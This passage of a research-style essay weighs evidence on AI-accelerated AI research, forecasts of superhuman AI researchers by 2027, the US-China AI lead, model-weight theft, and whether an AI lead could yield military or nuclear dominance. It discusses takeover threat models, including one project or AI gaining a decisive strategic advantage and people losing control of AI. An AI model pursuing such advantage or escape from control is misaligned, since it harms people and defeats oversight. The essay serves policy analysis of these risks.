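The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

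METR based its overall estimate of a doubling on all the evidence, including non-public evidence. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Most but not all of the team agreed with it.

METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, so its guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

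Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down, among other things. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Seeing the material might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

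The assessment also showed that the public learns about such changes late. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than a doubling. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models may have crossed its early warning threshold in mid-July. Governments that relied on Anthropic's public statements would have lost more than three months of a window that might last only a year or two.

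### From a doubling to a forecast of 2027

The forecasters' figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone follows from METR's estimates that overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress that much until about April 2027, so the real world was five months ahead on this measure. Yet in August AI Futures Project had estimated that reality was moving only 70–90% as fast as the scenario, with AI's contribution to research among the measures furthest behind. Research at Anthropic can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the revision came from learning what was already happening inside the company.

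A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the gain needed to double the pace of progress. AI progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research needs experiments as well as people. If both matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments does not grow any faster, researchers have to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also ups the rate at which easy ideas run out, so Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling progress today would require researchers to be ten times as productive.

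Informal polls of Anthropic's staff add little support for the ten-fold figure, although staff reported a similar gain of twelve-fold. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

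| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain inputs |
| Each point on the capabilities index adds more to research productivity than the last | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier |
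| Anthropic's share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027, with superintelligence in about a year |
| Productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If both milestones arrive in 2027, less than 12 months separate them. The forecasts therefore imply at least a 35–65% chance that AI will need no more than about a year to go from doing all AI research to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

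### How much the new forecasts depend on one report

The 1.7 figure depends on two uncertain numbers, the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. The table shows the speed-up that AI alone would cause under other assumptions.

| Overall speed-up | If AI causes half of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4, with all developers' models included | 1.20 | 1.32 |
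| 1.9, METR's main estimate from test scores | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3, the high figure that would not surprise METR | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The first two rows are within or very close to that range, so if the figure for all developers is closer to the truth, little in the report should have shocked anyone. The case for a sharp revision depends on both the higher speed-up and a large share for AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

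Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when the company introduced Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible. That is a good reason to trust METR's figure over public data, but it also means nobody can yet say whether OpenAI or Google has sped up in the same way.

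Industry-wide revenue is not a reliable check either. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had accelerated.

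METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a person can easily grade. Choosing what to study next is harder to grade, and a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do it better than anyone. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, but METR's evidence on bottlenecks is redacted.

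The February 2027 date deserves the least confidence, because it comes from a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. This works if the model is sound and the world is one of its rarer cases. But if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the remaining simulations may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and produce wrong forecasts. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which helps explain why full automation follows so soon. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later. They listed possible explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

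The simpler methods do not rely on the full model, and most still point to 2027. They are not independent, though, since nearly all use data from Anthropic. Most also leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late as well as too early. Together they make a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a serious possibility that governments should prepare for, but they provide much less evidence about how many months would then remain before superintelligence.

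### Other forecasts and the case for a longer gap

Other forecasts from November 2026 are similar or faster. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Both rely on Anthropic's data, as the AI Futures Project does, so they add less support than independent forecasts would.

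In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, going from full coding automation to superintelligence would take about 18 months instead of the scenario's 12, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised the 65% figure to 75%, which would shorten this period to 16 months. They warned that slower growth in training compute and staff could lengthen it.

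The recent pace may not last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo argued that progress had sped up since 2024 partly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They could not keep expanding it that fast once it used most of their training compute. Halstead suggested that AI's reliability and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Companies could then have excellent automated programmers for some time before they trusted AI to run their research.

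Ho and Whitfill's argument about the shortage of chips for experiments also supports a longer gap, because the shortage gets worse as the number of researchers grows. A company could reach the Automated Coder on schedule and then wait years for enough chips to reach superintelligence. Lifland's December forecast gave a 40% chance of a gap longer than three years, largely because of this possibility. METR's report measures how fast AI is improving now, so it does little to rule out such a delay.

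## How far ahead is the leader, and can the lead be kept?

The further behind a rival starts, the less its takeoff overlaps with the leader's. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months.

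### Measuring the gap between models

The usual way to measure the lead is to score a new Chinese model, find the older American model that it matches, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index. American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, within a range of four to 14.

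The measured lead depends on which abilities the testers choose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

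A company that picks its own tests can make the gap look almost closed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced its Kimi K3 model in July. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But British and American government testers found K3 closer to six months behind in cyber skills (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

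Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison roughly tracks the gap between the US and China. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests covered 70 narrow cyber skills, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that the gap is somewhat longer on exercises that take many steps. AI research also takes many steps, so short tests may understate the gap that matters most for takeoff.

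The size of the lead also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. It recalculates the scores many times from randomly resampled test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Using the open model's central score instead would raise the lag to six months.

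The newest estimate of the lead is also about six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first passed on 23 April. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) made this comparison and added that the *AI 2027* scenario also put China's leading company about six months behind in mid-2026.

The lead between the top American companies is harder to express in months. They release new models so often that the order can change several times a year, and one setback can erase a company's lead. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Larger leads have also disappeared quickly. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls that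 Google seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up more than developers as a whole could mean that Anthropic is now pulling away, but outsiders cannot see enough of its rivals' work to tell.

### What public measures miss

Public tests cover the models that companies release, which may be well behind the ones they use internally. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model in September over safety concerns. If American companies waited four months between finishing a model and releasing it, and Chinese companies waited one, a public gap of six months would mean a real gap of nine months.

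The lead could also be smaller than estimated. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so outsiders can see only part of what it can do. A government planning around a six-month lead should therefore allow for an error of several months in either direction.

Release dates also show only how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, while a negotiator needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. The two periods are equal if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed. But if the leader has just made a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months, as METR's estimate for Anthropic implies, a rival still working at the old pace would need a year to make the same progress.

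### Why the same lead can mean more

The same lead in months becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of software, normally grows tenfold a year. A developer with a six-month lead then has about 3 times (10^0.5) as much effective compute as its rival. If ten years of progress fit into one, a six-month lead equals five years of normal progress, and the developer has 100,000 times (10^5) as much.

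| Pace of progress | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Three times as fast | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Ten times as fast | 46 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The second row is closest to METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace. The last row is the outcome Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20% chance. Five years of ordinary progress is longer than the three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so two developers six months apart could have entirely different kinds of systems. Aschenbrenner similarly writes that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

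These gaps need not last. If the leader's progress stalls at some limit, a follower on the same path reaches that limit six months later and the gap closes. The lead's importance depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before then.

### Is computing power the more durable lead?

Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that America's main advantage is its chips, and that its lead of a few months in research matters much less. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Wang puts the ratio lower, at about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), in which Lennart Heim made a similar argument, gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

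With more chips, a country can run more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Nine times the chips can run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. A company can also use more chips to run more automated researchers and experiments, but research speeds up by less than the increase in chips because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and under a square-root rule a laboratory needs four times the computing power to work twice as fast. If the two laboratories started level and copied nothing from each other, then after a year the Chinese one would need almost 11 more months to reach the point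 the American one had already reached.

The square root is a judgement about how well research can be split up. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden used for extra researchers, the speed-up would be about 1.5. But they assumed no extra chips for experiments, so 0.3 is probably too low here.

The record since 2023 is a better reason for doubt. The United States has had far more computing power than China, yet Chinese models have not fallen steadily further behind, and on AISI's cyber tests the gap has shrunk. The spread of discoveries has probably offset much of the American advantage. This doesn't refute Parrack's argument, which grows stronger as AI does more of the research and additional chips add more directly to research capacity. But it suggests that more chips will produce a growing lead only if American companies can keep their discoveries secret.

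Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States does not. The AI Futures Project has also argued that the computing power in a single project matters more than the national total. Using Parrack's figures, suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If China puts half of its chips into research, one American company could match it with 0.5 units. That would leave 8.5 American units for other uses against 0.5 Chinese ones, which agrees with Parrack's ratio of roughly 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

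Pooling would matter more if China devoted all its computing power to research. With a nine-to-one national ratio, an American company that had a third of the American total and used all of it for research would have three times China's computing power, and by the square-root rule its research would be about 1.7 times as fast. A company with a ninth of the total would have no advantage. So if the American total is split among many companies, possibly none of them would have an advantage over China.

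Another objection is that export controls might fail. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to customers in China. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that controls should protect America's lead in total computing power, whereas current rules are meant to keep Chinese chips a generation behind. Some companies also get around the controls. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

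Even so, a lead in chips is hard to close quickly, because a rival has to make, buy or smuggle each chip and then find power for it. If China's computing power doubled every year relative to America's, closing a nine-to-one gap would still take just over three years. Parrack therefore treats the chip advantage as a lead of several years.

China would struggle to close the gap with its own chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as China's best. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that the most advanced chip factories depend on a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. It predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

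If a takeoff happened in those years, the United States would therefore probably still have most of its chip lead, but it might not if the takeoff came in the 2030s. China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

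### How theft and copying could erase a lead

A lead in models, unlike a lead in chips, can be lost very quickly. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the weights.

| What the rival obtains | What it still needs | How quickly the lead shrinks |
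|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | Overnight |
| Training methods and code | Data, chips and a training run | In months, since training alone takes about three |
| Answers from the leader's model | The rest of the training process | Gradually, and only in part |

In distillation, as McGuire describes it, a company sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and trains its own model on the replies. This replaces a significant part of an expensive training process at almost no cost, but the company still needs a lot of computing power for the rest.

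The three leading American laboratories and the White House accuse Chinese companies of distillation on a massive scale. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles that of Claude Fable. The name alone is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could learn it from Claude's text on the open web.

Nobody knows how much of China's position depends on such copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. A follower that depends on copying would slow down if the leader did, while one with strong research of its own could keep going and overtake. Either kind could be six months behind today, so the size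 of the gap cannot show which kind China is.

Theft would matter most once a company had a Superhuman AI Researcher. Aschenbrenner warns that China could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, and could reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions. The chip advantage limits this danger, because with a ninth of the computing power, China could run only about a ninth as many copies of the stolen model. In *AI 2027*, China steals an advanced model but is later two months behind because it lacks the chips to keep up. At ten times the ordinary pace, however, two months would equal 20 months of ordinary progress, a 46-fold gap.

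The public evidence about the companies' security is not reassuring. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, writes that they are not on track to withstand a state's hackers and would probably need help to do so. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it had access. Harjas adds that security startups have needed only hours to break into leading laboratories.

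The OpenAI break-in does not show that a thief could have taken a leading model, because the weights may be much better protected than staff accounts. But a state has more time and money than a startup, can recruit insiders, and would have strong reason to keep a success secret. Hacktron's access to internal code is worrying even if the weights were safe, because code can reveal training methods.

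### What each kind of lead means for the window

If the lead is a few months and takeoff lasts years, each side can respond to what the other does and neither can dictate terms, so the window could stay open through most of takeoff. But with a lead that small, waiting is dangerous for both sides, which makes them less willing to risk an agreement. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and that the leader would almost certainly race. He also doubts that a treaty could hold in a close race, because either side could break away and reach superintelligence first.

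A lead of a year or more would let the leader slow down without a deal. Anthropic (2026) argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. But if takeoff took only a year, a follower that far behind could lose its bargaining power before its own takeoff began. It would therefore have equally good reasons to seek an early agreement and to steal the leader's technology.

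A lead that a rival can steal is a poor basis for any plan. A government that expected to have six months for negotiations could lose them in a day. Theft might delay one country's dominance, but it would also put a second group of automated researchers to work, possibly with fewer precautions. That would bring forward the point at which people lose control of AI.

Better security reduces that risk but also makes the leader's advantage last longer, which leaves a rival less time to bargain. Negotiations therefore need to begin while the companies are still securing their models. If the AI Futures Project is right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, there is about a year at most to do both.

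## Can a lead be turned into military dominance, and how quickly?

To turn a lead in AI into military dominance, a country has to design weapons with it, build enough of them and trust them to work. If the leader is the United States or China, its main rival also has nuclear weapons. People who think a lead of months or a few years would be decisive mostly argue from past gaps in military technology, while those who doubt it mostly look at what an attacker would have to do to disarm a nuclear power.

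### The argument from past leads

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. By gradual he meant what Christiano expected, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough for a decisive advantage.

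No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because inventions spread. Britain passed laws to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to keep its secrets better, since it is much smaller than an economy and would have to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still didn't build an atomic bomb until four years after the United States.

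Kokotajlo also answered Christiano's point that no small group can out-research the rest of the world. In his toy model, every project can use published discoveries, but only the discoverer can use a secret one. The project with the most secrets can therefore draw on more ideas than any single rival, even if its rivals together discover far more. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a gradual takeoff would give one project or AI the ability to take over.

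### The mistake, and what survives it

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from early 2021, retracts the claim that a project could easily keep such a lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the lead is 12 months. If discovery becomes ten times as fast and the leader still has only 100 secret ideas, the lead shrinks to about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

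How far ahead the leader can get depends on how much of its progress is its own. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the lead in months stays the same, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, both projects speed up together and the lead in months shrinks sharply. A six-month lead becomes a large gap in ability only if it is still six months long after progress has sped up, and theft and distillation make that less likely.

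Commenters had raised other objections. Christiano argued that a project which refuses to sell its technology earns less, can buy fewer chips and falls behind projects that trade. Kokotajlo replied that investors sometimes fund unprofitable companies for years, and that a government could fund a secret project with taxes. Another commenter noted that the 30-year figure came from countries that were already a large part of the world, whereas an AI company would first have to grow enormously. A third commenter thought that the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry that supplied it did not exist yet.

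Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage and that leads of this size are fairly common. He also thinks one company could probably gain such an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. The argument is now more convincing for a country than for a company. It also implies that a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were about 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

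### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness reaches a similar figure from a more recent war, the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would produce a gap of that size. He writes that a lead of one to three years could be this decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. His separate claim that every month of lead matters is about safety.

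The coalition fought Iraq with weapons it had already built and trained with, whereas a laboratory 20 years ahead in design has no such weapons until somebody manufactures them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even a nuclear arsenal, with better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. For a lead of only months, he relies on methods that need much less manufacturing, such as superhuman hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons.

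*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's infrastructure or win conventional wars, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which a "strategic monopoly" would prevent. Aschenbrenner's evidence from the Gulf War supports only the possibility of subnuclear dominance.

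### What it takes to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed all three approaches in a November 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours.

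A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar barely works. Russia and China also move missiles on trucks. AI could combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to find submarines, and search satellite images for the trucks. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require equally good AI, such as decoys, recordings of submarine noise and netting over roads. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister to be used if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

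An attacker cannot rehearse on the real targets. A trial cyberattack on a rival's command network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of that secret network. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by trusting an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon.

Small chances of failure add up when an attacker has to destroy many targets. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance for each target.

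*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Whether a strike makes sense depends on how much victory is worth, the chance that the strike succeeds, the damage from retaliation if it fails, and the cost of the attack itself. If retaliation would kill 90 million people and the attack itself cost nothing, a strike with a 90% chance of success would make sense only to a leader who valued victory at least as much as 10 million lives. With a 37% chance, victory would have to be worth more than 150 million lives.

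The formula treats every failure as equally bad, but not all strategists do. Winter-Levy says many academics believe victory would be meaningless if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that thinks this way might act without being nearly certain of success.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects countries to remain vulnerable to nuclear attack however good AI becomes. A state without advanced AI could still smuggle a nuclear bomb into a city, and Fearon thinks invading such a state would be dangerous even with swarms of AI-controlled drones. But such arguments rest on methods that people can already imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of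 an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

### How long the weapons take to build

Major weapons take years to build even after they are designed. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Such long build times slow the defender as well as the attacker. If a rival's AI found a way to track today's submarines, a country that needs 11 years to build a new one might not be able to respond in time.

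Missile defence also takes time to build. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. The same essay says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single modern North Korean missile, because it would have to cover every possible launch site. Three years would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

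Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to take over engineering and paperwork, cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very precise, low-yield warheads would also reduce the death toll from a first strike to tens of thousands, which might make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

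But a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, which requires a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, the direct cost of products and services makes up 31% to 51% of spending, so if AI did all their research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. Production would also have to become much cheaper, as Pimpale expects for some components whose price is mostly for design and testing. The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is doubtful for China, whose own AI is only months behind.

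Satellites and interceptors give a rival some warning. Winter-Levy is more concerned about AI that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects, because nobody outside would see the improvement. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether great powers would notice a competitor approaching superintelligence. If AI improved faster than rivals could adapt, the leader might have a brief opportunity to strike. The Soviet Union was similarly vulnerable between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking its submarines, though never good enough to disarm it.

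### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. It neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or a reputation as aggressors. The early arsenal also limited what the United States could do, because it was small and bombers had to carry every weapon deep into Soviet territory.

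If moral and political restraint prevented an attack, whoever leads in AI might be less restrained. If the arsenal was too small, automated factories could remove that obstacle. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, and argues that the United States would have been sorely tempted to strike. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its weapons.

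If a takeoff sped up progress tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, slightly more than the four years of the US nuclear monopoly. It would also apply to every kind of weapon instead of just one. The monopoly shows that a lead does not automatically turn into dominance, but these differences make it weak evidence that a lead of months could never be enough.

A leader may also be able to win but decide not to. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that lets a country get its way while losing almost nothing. A country with only a decisive advantage might still lose a few cities, or the gains from trade with its rival.

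### Doubts that the winner would dominate

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would dominate the others. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They doubt that any single step in ability would be decisive. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly factories produce them.

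They add that the follower could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Even so, they call it an open question whether anyone could get far enough ahead, because more efficient algorithms might lead to even better ones and quickly produce a large lead.

### The time each position implies

| Position | What military dominance would require | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A lead of about 4 to 36 months, kept for a few years | Stated |
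| Aschenbrenner | A lead of 1 to 3 years, or "mere months" in a fast intelligence explosion | Stated |
| Pimpale | About 8 to 10 years from 2026 | Inferred from the stated date, the mid-2030s |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | At least 3 years to build missile defences, and probably out of reach against China | Stated |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Probably years, even after a sudden breakthrough | Inferred; Winter-Levy calls the delay unknowable |
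| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Years, if dominance depends on mass-producing weapons | Inferred |
| Fearon | No length of time, as long as nuclear vulnerability lasts | Inferred |

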